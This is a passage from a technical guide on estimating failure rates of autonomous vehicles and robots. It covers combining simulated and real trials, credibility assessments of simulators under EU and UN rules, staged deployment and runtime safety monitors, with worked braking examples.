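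Software updates make the problem worse because an update can fix one fault and introduce another, so miles driven with the old version are weaker evidence about the new one. If the fleet of 3,791 cars received new software every month, each version would drive about 69 million miles. Even if no one died in those miles, they would show only that the fatality rate was below 4.3 per 100 million miles, which is about four times the human rate. A developer can argue that most of the old evidence still applies after a small update, but would need evidence to support that claim.

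The self-driving miles also have to be comparable to the human-driven ones. Thomas (2016) pointed out in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a short reply on a system-safety mailing list, that the self-driving fleet must meet the same range of conditions as the human-driven fleet, and equally often. If the self-driving fleet stays off the road in heavy rain, for example, its miles don't show how it drives in that weather.

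### Correcting a simulated failure rate

A developer with a few hundred real trials can use them to correct a large simulated test. The method has three steps:

1. Run the simulator on a large set of N cases and calculate the share that fail.
2. Run another n cases as paired tests.
3. Calculate the average difference between the real and simulated results in the paired cases, and add it to the simulated failure rate.

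Let s be 1 if a simulated run fails and 0 if it passes, and let r be the same for a real run. The estimate of the real failure rate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ sⱼ + (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − sᵢ)

The first sum covers the large simulated set, and the second covers the pairs. If both sets come from the same range of conditions, the simulator's bias enters the first term with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign, so on average it cancels out. With separate sets of independent cases, the variance is

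Var(p̂) = Var(s)/N + Var(r − s)/n

The first part shrinks as the developer runs more simulations. The second part depends on the number of real trials and on how often the simulated and real results disagree.

Suppose a system fails in 2% of 10,000 simulated cases. In 200 cases run both in simulation and in the real world, it fails 8 times in the real world and 5 times in simulation, including 4 cases where it fails in both.

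| | Real machine passes | Real machine fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated machine passes | 191 | 4 |
| Simulated machine fails | 1 | 4 |

The difference r − s is +1 in four cases, −1 in one and 0 in the other 195, so it averages 3/200, or 1.5%. Adding this to the simulator's 2% gives a corrected estimate of 3.5%, which means the simulator alone would have underestimated the failure rate by nearly half.

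The variance of the difference is 5/200 − 0.015² = 0.0248, and the variance of a single simulated result is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the error due to chance, is therefore

√(0.0196/10,000 + 0.0248/200) = 0.0112, or about 1.1 percentage points

The 200 real trials alone would give an estimate of 4% with a standard error of √(0.04 × 0.96/200), or about 1.4 points. To reach 1.1 points without a simulator, the developer would need about 305 real trials. Running a million simulated cases instead of 10,000 would barely help, because almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 pairs.

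The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, runs from 1.3% to 5.7%. It relies on the normal approximation, which is rough here because the correction depends on just five disagreements. One more missed failure would raise the estimate to 4%. For the real trials alone, the same approximation gives 1.3% to 6.7%, while an exact calculation gives 1.7% to 7.7%. A developer deciding how large to make the next stage of release should use the upper end of a cautious interval, not the estimate.

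Agreement between simulation and reality on individual cases matters more than agreement on the totals. If the 8 real and 5 simulated failures had occurred in 13 different cases, the estimate would still be 3.5%, but its standard error would be 1.8 points, which is larger than if the simulator had been ignored.

### How many real trials this has saved

Statisticians call this kind of correction *prediction-powered inference*. Astronomers can use it to classify galaxies, with people labelling a few images reliably and a computer labelling the rest less reliably. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues applied their version, SureSim, to a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items (*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, 2025).

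The researchers paired about 120 real objects, mostly toy food and utensils, with digital models, and drew random samples of 60 pairs to test the method with limited data. For extra simulated cases, they used objects from a large online collection. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a closely related method called *control variates*. It multiplies the simulated results by a weight β before using them in the correction:

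p̂ = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − β sᵢ) + (β/N) Σ sⱼ

With β = 1 this is the formula above, and with β = 0 it ignores the simulator. The best weight depends on the correlation ρ between paired real and simulated results. With that weight, the variance is

Var(p̂) = (Var(r)/n) × (1 − ρ² N/(N + n))

With unlimited simulation, the share of real trials that a developer can save is therefore ρ², or 81% at a correlation of 0.9 but only 25% at 0.5. In the worked example, the correlation is 0.62 and the best weight is about 0.76. With that weight, the 200 pairs are worth about 322 real trials instead of 305.

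| Test | Pairs | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badithela and colleagues, robot arm, first policy | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Badithela and colleagues, second policy, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| Badithela and colleagues, second policy, three starting positions | 60 | −0.05 | None |
| Luo and colleagues, cars at junctions | 138 | 0.995 | 83% |
| Luo and colleagues, four-legged robot | 200 | 0.07 | None |

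In the third row, removing one hard starting position eliminated the saving. The simulator's results distinguished hard positions from easy ones but didn't predict which objects would cause trouble in the easy positions. A developer should therefore measure the correlation in a pilot test before building thousands of simulated cases.

In the car experiment, 138 pairs and 781 further simulations gave as precise an estimate as 807 real drives, but Luo and colleagues were estimating the car's average closest distance to another vehicle, not its crash rate. An average of about 10 m is little help in estimating how often that distance falls to zero. The simulator also recreated the same recorded drives with the same driving policy, which probably helps explain why its distances matched the real ones so closely.

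For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues tried to make the simulator more useful by training a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62. They say the improvement would otherwise have taken 38% more real tests, but that figure doesn't count the 50 pairs they used to train the model. The variance fell by only about 6%.

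The methods also differ in their guarantees. SureSim's intervals are valid even for small samples, provided the real and simulated cases come from the same distribution. The paper had to assume this because its extra simulated objects came from a different collection. In its test of a control-variate method on a problem with a known answer, that method's intervals sometimes contained the true average less often than their stated confidence level, so narrower intervals from it may not be an improvement.

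### Putting a limit on the reality gap

These methods work best for failures that occur about once every hundred trials. If 200 paired trials show no disagreement, the variance formula gives the correction a standard error of zero, but by the 3/n rule, the simulator could still be missing a real failure in up to 1.5% of cases. More simulation can't lower that limit. To confirm a rate of one death per 100 million miles this way, a developer would need about as many paired miles as the real miles Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed.

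Another approach is to assume a limit on the gap and add it to the simulated failure rate. If γ is the most by which the simulator can understate the failure rate, then

real failure rate ≤ upper bound on simulated failure rate + γ

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) describes a method of this type by Vincent and colleagues and notes that its bound holds only if the assumed gap is right. In the worked example, the upper bound on the simulated rate is about 2.2%. A developer who assumed a gap of one percentage point would report a limit of 3.2%, below the corrected estimate of 3.5%. Assuming a gap of ten points would be safer, but the resulting limit of about 12.2% would be useless for most purposes.

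Developers can use paired runs to measure a limit on the gap between simulation and reality instead of assuming one. If the simulated and real paths differ by at most 40 cm in 300 independent runs, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the paths in at least 99% of future runs will also differ by at most 40 cm, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule. The remaining 1% may differ by any amount. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) adds random disturbances, scaled to a probabilistic limit on the gap, to every step of the simulated motion and checks whether the controller still keeps the machine safe.

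Chen and Weng's own method gives a valid bound however bad the simulators are. For each possible failure rate, the method starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each real trial before seeing the result, using the simulators only to choose the bets. If the proposed rate is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The method can therefore rule out any rate against which the stake reaches 20. Bad simulators lead to bad bets, which rule out fewer rates and leave the interval wide but still valid.

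The 3/n rule is the special case in which a gambler bets everything on success. The stake grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p) after each trial without a failure and reaches 20 times its starting value after about 3/p trials. One failure would lose the whole stake, so the program makes smaller bets, which let it continue after a few failures.

Chen and Weng report intervals that are 52% narrower on average than those of other methods, and 32% narrower with 30 or fewer real trials. The average includes older, more conservative methods, so it doesn't show the gain over the best alternative. A more practical benefit may be that the developer can check the result after every trial and stop at any time. With most other methods, stopping as soon as the results look good makes the stated confidence level wrong.

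### Importance sampling for rare failures

Even a simulator can take a long time to produce a rare failure. *Importance sampling* means simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then giving each result less weight to compensate. If x is one simulated case, p(x) is how likely it is in real operation and q(x) is how likely the developer has made it in the test, the estimated failure rate is

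p̂ = (1/N) Σ fail(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where fail(x) is 1 if the simulated machine fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a child runs into the road on one drive in 10,000, and the simulated car hits the child in 5% of those cases, so the collision rate is 5 per million drives. With random simulation, a developer would need about five million drives to see 25 collisions. If the developer instead puts a running child in half of 1,000 simulated drives, about 25 will end in a collision. The developer then weights each collision by the child's real frequency divided by the simulated one, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated rate is 25 × 0.0002/1,000, which is again 5 per million.

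This method needs far fewer simulated drives, but only for estimating the danger the developer chose to emphasize. The other 500 drives had no running child, and each counts for about two ordinary drives. A single collision among them would have raised the estimate from 5 to about 2,000 per million. Because there were none, the developer can conclude only that the collision rate in ordinary driving is below 0.6%. The estimate also depends directly on p(x). If children actually run out on one drive in 2,000, the true rate is five times as high, and running more simulations will not reveal the error.

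Programs can now search for the dangerous cases. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested commercial software for self-driving lorries by adding errors to the perceived position of a vehicle cutting in ahead of the lorry. In 2,000 simulations with random errors, the lorry never hit the other vehicle. A search based on reinforcement learning caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 simulations. Another search, which looked for more varied and more likely errors, caused collisions in 3% of 300.

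The searches chose errors that would cause collisions, so these percentages don't estimate how often the lorry would crash. The sensor errors were also assumed rather than measured. For a vehicle 50 m ahead, the typical error along the road was 2 m, which the researchers treated as the worst that an acceptable sensor would produce. The searches are useful for finding faults to fix, but estimating the real failure rate from them requires the right weights and a measured distribution of sensor errors.

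*Subset simulation* instead breaks a rare event into more likely steps. If one drive in ten brings the car within 5 m of a pedestrian, one in ten of those brings it within 2 m, and one in ten of those ends in a collision, the collision rate is one in 1,000. The program can estimate the probability of each step from a few hundred runs by starting new runs with conditions close to those of the most dangerous ones so far. *From Research to Practice* (2026), which asked practitioners about research on testing self-driving cars, found that some already use similar techniques. They warned that these methods struggle when a scenario has many variables.

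### Four assumptions to check

**The paired tests must represent the conditions in which the system will operate.** Suppose a simulator understates the failure rate by 10 points in rain and 0.5 points in dry weather, and it rains on 10% of trips. The right correction is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45 points. A developer who runs all the paired tests on dry days will add only 0.5 points. One who runs half of them in rain will add 5.25 points, unless the calculation gives the rainy tests less weight. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that real test data often over-represent interesting or dangerous situations.

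**The trials must be independent.** *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be linked by a shared setup or operator. If a developer runs 200 trials over 20 days, ten a day, and results from the same day have a correlation of 0.2, the trials contain only as much information as 71 independent ones. The standard error in the worked example would then be about 1.9 points instead of 1.1. Spreading the trials over more days, places and machines is better than repeating them in a single afternoon.

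**The correction applies to only one version of the software, the simulator and the machine.** After an update, the developer can rerun all 10,000 simulated cases overnight, but the 200 real results still come from the old version. Luo and colleagues suggest treating records from an earlier version like simulated results, as predictions to correct with some new real trials. The old records help only if they predict the new results.

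**The estimate is reliable only if every important hazard appears in the simulations or the real trials.** If the simulator has no flooded roads and none of the paired trips meets one, floods affect neither the estimate nor its standard error. Suppose one trip in 1,000 meets a flood and the car fails in half of them. That adds 500 failures per million trips, but there is an 82% chance that 200 randomly chosen real trips include no flood. Developers therefore have to look for such hazards in accident reports, weather records and the experience of people who work in the area.

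## Showing a regulator that simulation evidence can be trusted

A regulator who receives an estimated failure rate has to decide whether to trust the simulator that produced it. The developer built the simulator, chose the test cases and wrote the report, and the regulator can't repeat 10,000 simulated cases on a road. A *credibility assessment* is a documented argument that a simulator is accurate enough for a stated use. In the European Union, manufacturers of self-driving cars need one to use simulated tests for approval, and the United Nations adopted rules with a similar aim in June 2026.

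### Whether the law requires a smaller reality gap

The main EU text is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. It requires the vehicle to be free from unreasonable risk, meaning more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. EU law sets no maximum size for the reality gap, but a manufacturer that uses simulation to show that its vehicle meets this requirement must justify that "the tolerance for sim-real correlation is acceptable for the test objective".

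Safety requires closing the gap between simulation and reality only where a mismatch could make the evidence for a particular claim wrong. A 2 m error in stopping distance might be acceptable on an empty industrial site but not outside a school.

Other clauses support this reading. A manufacturer may leave aspects of the world out of a simulator if the omission doesn't significantly affect the simulator's intended use. The assessment produces an "envelope", the range of uses for which the authority can rely on the tool.

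One clause seems to go further, requiring the manufacturer to choose enough validation scenarios that the simulator will perform in the same manner outside them. No finite number of tests can prove that it will. The UN test guidelines are more realistic. Lambertenghi and colleagues explain that the guidelines recommend comparing virtual with physical results and justifying any extrapolation beyond the scenarios compared. The researchers think this supports a bounded assessment but doesn't establish that a car's perception is robust in general.

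Simulation may not replace the physical tests listed in the EU regulation, so even a perfect simulator would not be enough for approval. The tests include braking for a stationary pedestrian and for one who crosses at 5 km/h. Another test checks that the car doesn't brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it could safely drive over, such as a manhole lid, so a manufacturer can't pass by making the car stop for everything.

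### Stating a claim about braking in rain

Suppose a company claims that its car will stop before reaching a pedestrian standing in its lane, at speeds of up to 54 km/h (15 m/s) and in rain of up to 25 mm an hour. Most of the company's evidence comes from simulation.

This claim can be false even if no part of the car breaks. The regulation separates dangers caused by faults from dangers caused by a working system that isn't good enough, such as a sensor that fails to detect a person in the rain. ISO 26262 covers the first kind, and ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers the second. EU assessors must be competent in both.

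The company first has to describe the test objective and how it will use the results. It must also consider how badly a simulator error could hurt someone and how much the simulated results influence the driving system. The tyre and sensor models would need a full assessment, while a program that draws shop signs in the background might need none.

The assumptions in the company's simulator are a wet-road grip of 0.5, a delay of 0.35 s before the brakes act, and sensors that recognise the pedestrian from 35 m away. By the stopping-distance formula used earlier, the car travels 5.25 m during the delay and 22.9 m while braking, so it stops after 28.2 m with 6.8 m to spare.

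The company must also explain how the simulator's assumptions limit the evidence it provides. If the simulator assumes new tyres, a clean camera lens and an even film of water on the road, the company has no evidence about worn tyres in a deep puddle or drops of water on the lens. It can either test those conditions in another way or exclude them from the claim.

### Checking the program

The manufacturer must check the simulator's code for errors and look for combinations of inputs that produce unstable or unrealistic behaviour. It must also estimate the numerical errors that arise because the simulator advances time in steps.

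A simple program might assume that the car keeps its starting speed throughout each time step. Because a braking car is slowing down, the program overstates the braking distance by half the distance the car covers in one step at its initial speed. With steps of 0.05 s at 15 m/s, the error is about 38 cm. Halving the step halves the error, so the company can run the test with shorter and shorter steps until the result barely changes. It can also compare the result with the formula's exact answer.

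The manufacturer then has to do a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and recording the effect to find out which ones matter most. The table shows what happens when each of the three main values in the rain example is 10% worse than the company assumed.

| Error in the simulator | Pedestrian recognised at | Stopping distance | Room to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 m | 28.2 m | 6.8 m |
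| Delay 10% longer | 35.0 m | 28.7 m | 6.3 m |
| Grip 10% lower | 35.0 m | 30.7 m | 4.3 m |
| Recognition distance 10% shorter | 31.5 m | 28.2 m | 3.3 m |
| All three | 31.5 m | 31.3 m | 0.2 m |

The company should therefore measure the recognition distance most carefully. The last row also shows that even if different teams or suppliers had each validated their own model to within 10%, the complete simulator could hide almost the entire loss of the safety margin.

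*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) compares five approaches to assessing credibility, including the EU regulation and a NASA standard. It finds that all five are designed for single models, and none offers a systematic way to judge a simulator assembled from several. It suggests studying how much each model's error affects the result that the decision depends on.

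The simplest way to test a simulation's inputs is to change them one at a time from their normal settings, which takes only 51 runs for 50 inputs. But this can miss effects that appear under other conditions or when several inputs change together. Repeating it from ten randomly chosen starting points takes 510 runs and may show that such combined effects exist, though it doesn't measure them precisely.

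### Comparing with physical tests in artificial rain

The company now needs paired tests on a wet track. Real rain can't be scheduled, so the company would probably use a facility with sprinklers, whose rain also differs from natural rain. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from two European facilities.

| Facility | Rain setting | Average rain measured |
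|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 mm/h | 8.7 mm/h |
| CARISSMA | 25 mm/h | 17.4 mm/h |
| CARISSMA | 50 mm/h | 31.2 mm/h |
| PAVIN | 50 mm/h | 39 mm/h |
| PAVIN | 101 mm/h | 83 mm/h |

If the company set the CARISSMA sprinklers to 25 mm/h, it would have evidence for rain of only about 17 mm/h. A higher setting isn't always a harder test either. In another experiment that Xia and colleagues describe, a lidar registered fewer points on its target as the artificial rain became heavier, but the number partly recovered at the highest setting, 120 mm/h. The experimenters attributed this to a change of nozzles, which altered the size and pattern of the drops.

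Xia and colleagues propose judging artificial rain along the path between the sensor and its target. They compared the size and speed of the drops with about 10,000 samples of real rain, and used lidar readings from real rain as a further check. The artificial rain along their two preferred paths, both in the same 2.4 by 7.2 m area, was equivalent to real rain of about 11.5 and 8.3 mm/h. Even if the rain is measured well, a test in an area of that size can't show whether the car would recognise someone through 35 m of rain, because the laser pulses meet far fewer drops than they would over the longer distance.

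The regulation lets the manufacturer validate the simulator in parts, as a whole, or both, depending on its structure and purpose. For this claim, the manufacturer could test the tyres on a wet track and the sensors in a rain hall, but it would have no evidence about the whole sequence from detecting the pedestrian to stopping. At least some runs should test the tyres and sensors together.

Suppose the company makes 30 independent runs in artificial rain, and each real stopping distance is within a metre of the simulated one. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, it can say with 95% confidence that at least 90% of further runs would agree to within a metre. This conclusion applies only to runs with the same kind of rain, road surface, tyres and pedestrian dummy.

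### Uncertainty, versions and staff

The manufacturer must estimate the uncertainty in the inputs and in the model, work out how it affects the results, and add a suitable safety margin. It should also try to separate natural variation, such as the difference between one wet road and another, from uncertainty that more measurements could reduce.

Suppose the company's measurements show that wet grip can fall to 0.4, the delay can reach 0.5 s, and the recognition distance can shrink to 30 m. If all three happened at once, the car would hit the pedestrian at about 7 m/s (25 km/h), although the simulated test with normal values left 6.8 m to spare. From 48 km/h, the car would stop in 29.3 m, just short of the pedestrian. Lowering the speed limit in rain is a simple way to provide the margin.

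The company must store every version of the simulator that it used for certification and record which version produced each result. An assessor could then see, for example, that an engineer had updated the rain model after the track tests but before the 10,000 simulated runs. If the simulator uses random numbers, the company must also be able to repeat a run exactly, so that the assessor can examine a particular failure.

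Finally, the company has to document the training of both the people who validate the simulator and those who use it. Someone who doesn't know that the simulated lens is always clean might use the simulator to test driving behind a lorry in heavy spray. All this evidence goes into a "simulation handbook", which the manufacturer must maintain for as long as it uses the simulator.

An assessor who read this company's handbook could accept a narrower claim than the one it made:

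| | The company's claim | What its evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Up to 54 km/h | Up to 48 km/h |
| Rain | Up to 25 mm/h | Up to about 17 mm/h |
| Road and tyres | Any wet road, any legal tyres | Even film of water, tyres like those tested |
| Camera lens | Any condition | Clean |
| Pedestrian | Anyone standing in the lane | People similar to the test dummy |
| Software | Current and later versions | The version tested |

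Even the narrower claim depends on the company having measured the recognition distance through enough real or realistic rain. If it took that distance from the simulator alone, it would have no physical evidence for the most influential number in the assessment.

### The UN rules and national approaches in 2026

The UN has two new sets of rules on automated driving, each under a different international agreement. The first is a global technical regulation (GTR), and the second, UN Regulation No. 185, has the same technical aims. The GTR entered the UN's registry on 24 June 2026 by a consensus vote that included the United States, China, Britain and the EU, according to the *Proposal for a final report on the development of the GTR* (2026) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum on vehicle rules.

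Both depend heavily on a *safety case*, the manufacturer's structured argument, with evidence, that its vehicle is safe. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The quality of a manufacturer's simulation evidence therefore matters more than it would under a fixed list of track tests.

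UNECE's *Draft provisions for virtual testing credibility assessment* (2024) proposed turning the UN's earlier guidelines on simulation into binding provisions. UNECE's *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) describes a late amendment that added a duty to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. A separate UNECE regulation on driver-assistance systems, which leave a human responsible for driving, has its own annex on the credibility of virtual tests.

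Authorities still need to agree on how to apply the new rules. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) was a draft that experts expected to restructure and refine for a meeting in September 2026. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, called the regulations a beginning rather than the "definitive validation" of the technology.

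NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that after a vote for the global regulation, each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it, or give written notice of why it can't. The vote itself doesn't make the regulation national law. In January 2026, NHTSA asked the public whether the draft was technically sound and whether it conflicted with existing US safety standards.

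The United States is also preparing its first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. NHTSA said in July 2026 that it was speeding up this work, according to an opinion article in Streetsblog. The article doesn't mention simulation, so it doesn't indicate whether a manufacturer could use simulated tests to show that its vehicles meet the standards.

Britain supported the global regulation, and its vehicle-approval law already includes general conditions for virtual testing. The UK government's *The Road Vehicles and Non-Road Mobile Machinery (Type-Approval)* (2022) amends the appendix that sets these conditions for manufacturers and technical services, which test vehicles for the approval authority. The appendix isn't specific to self-driving cars, so it doesn't substitute for the detailed steps in the EU regulation.

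China's approach appears to be more prescriptive. China's representative said in January 2026 that the national regulation builds on the UN draft but adds more detailed provisions, according to UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). UNECE also summarises a method China has presented for testing whether automated cars obey traffic rules. The method divides driving into 12 core tasks with 398 evaluation criteria, and combines simulation with tests on closed sites and real roads. A long list of criteria makes it easier to compare manufacturers, but each simulated result can be trusted only if the simulator is accurate enough for that criterion.

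The EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) kept the existing steps for assessing a simulator's credibility. It added technical rules for automated valet parking, as a step towards approving cars with this feature in unlimited numbers instead of at most 1,500 of each type a year.

### Using the same steps for drones and service robots

The EU regulation covers passenger and goods vehicles, so it doesn't require the maker of a delivery drone or a hospital robot to write a simulation handbook. Pavement delivery robots may eventually come under UN vehicle rules. Expert groups concluded that these robots might need their own vehicle category, according to UNECE (2026).

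Developers can use the specific safety claim they are making to decide what their simulator must reproduce. Suppose a drone maker claims that a false height reading won't make its flight software stop the motors in mid-air, as happened in the two Amazon crashes in Oregon. To test that claim, the simulator needs the real flight software and realistic sensor faults, but not an accurate model of city wind. The most important missing evidence might be on whether the backup sensor can fail at the same time as the main one.

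A developer might claim that a service robot never presses on a trapped person's chest with more than 140 N. The 20 kg robot in the earlier example reaches that force at about 0.2 m/s against a chest of typical stiffness. If the chest is 50% stiffer, the force rises to 173 N, and the robot would have to slow to 0.16 m/s to stay within the limit. The developer can't measure the chest stiffness of everyone in a hospital, but can allow for that uncertainty by lowering the robot's speed. Realistic lighting in the simulated corridor wouldn't support this claim, though it could be essential to a claim that the robot sees people in time.

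### When developers assess their own tools

The main objection to credibility assessments is that developers do most of the assessing themselves. Barbedienne and colleagues, some of whom work for the carmakers Renault and Stellantis, found that the existing frameworks rely largely on self-reported information, with few ways to verify it independently. They consider the EU regulation a useful baseline but find it general and qualitative.

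Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer sets the threshold for agreement between simulation and reality in its own analysis, then shows that the simulator meets it. A company that chose its threshold after seeing the results could make a poor simulator look good, because a small change to the threshold can greatly alter how well a simulator appears to match reality, as the track study by Fremont and colleagues showed. The new EU rules on valet parking are stricter in one respect, because the approval authority sets the pass-or-fail criteria for the car itself.

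To protect its designs, a supplier may give a carmaker a sensor model that the carmaker can run but not inspect. The EU regulation requires the carmaker to explain why it trusts such outside contributions. Barbedienne and colleagues say suppliers sometimes can't share test data, which would be stronger evidence than an explanation.

One way to build trust in simulation evidence is to audit the manufacturer. The EU requires manufacturers to carry out periodic, independent internal audits of their safety processes, for example every two years, and an authority's certificate for a manufacturer's safety management lasts at most three years. The authority also spot-checks the safety argument and may audit the simulation handbook. Auditors can find missing records and untrained staff, but they can't tell that simulated rain is too easy to see through unless somebody compares it with real rain.

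The regulation is also unclear about how far the authority may question the competence of the company's staff. It states that the authority "may not substitute its judgment" on this "with that of the manufacturer". Literally, this means that the authority must form its own opinion instead of adopting the company's. But the sentence may be badly worded and intended to forbid the authority from overruling the company, which is nearly the opposite.

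Physical tests by the authority are a stronger safeguard. The EU authority must check selected functions of the car on a track and observe the car in real driving. But these tests check the simulator only if someone also simulates the same runs and compares the results. Physical tests of the complete simulation tool are optional for the authority.

The number and choice of tests matter too. Suppose one in 20 of a simulator's passes is wrong. Ten physical tests chosen at random from the passes have only a 40% chance of including a wrong one, and the authority would need 59 for a 95% chance. If it instead chose cases close to the pass-or-fail boundary, where perhaps one pass in three is wrong, ten tests would have a 98% chance of including at least one error. As with other paired tests, the company should submit its simulated results first.

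Under the UN rules, some confirmatory tests may take place in simulation. Guidance proposed to UNECE would allow this if the test is within the simulator's scope and capability. An assessor could use such a test to try scenarios that the manufacturer hadn't considered. But if the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, any error in its tyre or sensor models will also affect the confirmatory test. Virtual tests are therefore a poor way to check the simulator, though they are a reasonable way to check the driving software's decisions.

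Disclosure could let more people look for errors. The EU regulation requires the manufacturer to give the simulation handbook to the authority, but its rules on credibility don't require publication. Companies have reasons to keep parts of a handbook secret, such as a supplier's sensor design, but those reasons don't apply to a list of the conditions in which they have compared the simulator with reality. The Streetsblog article proposes that companies publish a "safety contract" explaining how their robotaxis behave around emergency crews, cyclists and blocked lanes. If the contract also listed the tested conditions, a city official could see, for example, that a company had never compared its simulated rain with real rain heavier than 17 mm/h, and ask for more tests before the wet season.

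## Releasing in stages and limiting the harm of errors that remain

Simulator errors that nobody has found remain after a machine is approved. A developer can limit the harm from these errors by releasing the machine in stages, so that unexpected behavior first appears in a few places, at low speed and with someone ready to intervene.

### From the track to open operation

The table gives a plausible sequence of stages for a self-driving car. The final limits on speed and rain are the ones the evidence supported in the previous section's braking example.

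| Stage | Where and when | Who supervises | What should halt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track | Closed site, with dummies instead of people | Driver in the car | The car hits a dummy that it avoided in simulation |
| Supervised road trips | A few streets, dry, daylight, up to 30 km/h | Trained driver in the car | The driver has to prevent a collision |
| First driverless trips | The same streets and conditions | Remote staff, with a crew nearby | Any injury, or a repeated traffic offence |
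| Wider service | One new condition at a time: darkness, then rain up to 17 mm/h, then speeds up to 48 km/h | Remote staff | Any injury, or more failures than a preset number |

A delivery drone could first fly over an empty field, and a hospital robot could first work in a corridor at night. If a developer adds darkness and rain at the same time and the failure rate rises, the developer won't know which one caused the increase.

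The developer should write down the stopping rules before each stage begins, because a company that has just announced a launch will be tempted to carry on. One injury is reason enough to stop the fleet, but milder failures need a numerical threshold. Suppose the developer expects one unnecessary emergency stop per 1,000 trips. Four or more in 1,000 trips would then happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so it is reasonable to pause at the fourth. This rule isn't very sensitive, because even if the true rate is five per 1,000, there is a 27% chance of seeing three or fewer stops in 1,000 trips.

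When a human supervisor brakes in time to prevent a crash, the car's error can go missing from the statistics. The developer should count the trip as a failure if the car would otherwise have hit something, which usually has to be determined in simulation. Supervised miles also accumulate slowly. According to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*, an article that strongly favours the lorry companies' approach, Aurora Innovation drove more than 3 million autonomous miles with safety drivers before it began commercial driverless deliveries in May 2025. Even if nobody had died in exactly 3 million miles, that would show only that the death rate was below one per million miles, which is about 90 times the average rate for US traffic.

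Each software update should go through the simulated tests again and then a fixed set of track tests before it goes to a small part of the fleet. This limited release catches only frequent faults. If a fault causes 1.5 traffic offences a week across a whole fleet, a trial on 5% of the cars will produce one offence about every 13 weeks.

### Why clean trials can't justify growth by themselves

After n trials without a failure, the 3/n rule limits the failure rate to 3/n with 95% confidence. If the next stage has m trials, the expected number of failures is then at most 3m/n. Suppose the developer will accept at most 0.1 expected failures in that stage:

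3m/n ≤ 0.1, so m ≤ n/30

A delivery robot with 3,000 clean trips may therefore make only 100 more in the next stage. If those are clean too, the total is 3,100, and the following stage may have 103 trips. At this rate, the developer needs 22 stages to double the original 3,000 clean trips. A company that wants to run 3,000 trips a day would need 90,000 clean trips to justify the first day.

The calculation also assumes that the new trips are like the old ones, but most companies expand into new streets, weather or hours. It also treats the trips as independent, although a single flood or faulty update can affect many machines at once.

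Expansion therefore requires something besides the clean record, such as further evidence. If paired tests, simulation and checks of individual components together support an upper limit of 0.02% on the failure rate instead of 0.1%, the robot may make 500 trips in the next stage. Such evidence can also count against expansion. With the upper limit of 5.7% in the earlier example, the expected number of failures reaches 0.1 in fewer than two trips.

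The developer can also make failures less harmful. If a fraction h of failures would injure someone, and the developer accepts 0.1 expected injuries instead of 0.1 failures, the limit becomes

m ≤ n / (30h)

If one failure in 50 causes an injury, h is 0.02, and after 3,000 trips without a failure the developer can run 5,000 more. Lower speeds, soft bumpers and good emergency stops reduce h. But the developer needs evidence for h too, and a robot whose failures are harmless in a corridor may hurt someone if it fails at the top of a staircase.

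Somebody has to accept the risk that remains. A developer who expands ten times faster than the formula allows accepts up to one expected failure, and should report that number to the authority or city concerned, because pedestrians will bear part of the risk.

### A simple controller that takes over

A *runtime monitor* is a separate check that watches a machine in operation and triggers a safer behaviour when limits are crossed. In one common design, a complicated learned policy does the driving, and a simple controller that engineers can analyse thoroughly waits in reserve. At every step:

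1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the machine would be one step later if it obeyed.
3. The monitor checks whether the simple controller could still bring the machine to a safe stop from there.
4. If it could, the policy's command goes through. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

The monitor has to look ahead because a car that is already too close to a pedestrian has no safe command left.

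For a car, the simple controller might brake as hard as possible. The monitor then has to calculate the stopping distance from values for delay and grip. The table shows what happens with three monitors in the earlier example of a car approaching a pedestrian at 15 m/s, ignoring the short distance the car covers in one step.

| Monitor's assumptions | It brakes at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delay 0.2 s, grip 0.8 (copied from the simulator) | 17.3 m | The car hits the pedestrian at 9.1 m/s |
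| Delay 0.35 s, grip 0.6 (correct) | 24.4 m | The car just stops in time |
| Delay 0.5 s, grip 0.4 (cautious) | 36.2 m | The car stops with 11.8 m to spare |

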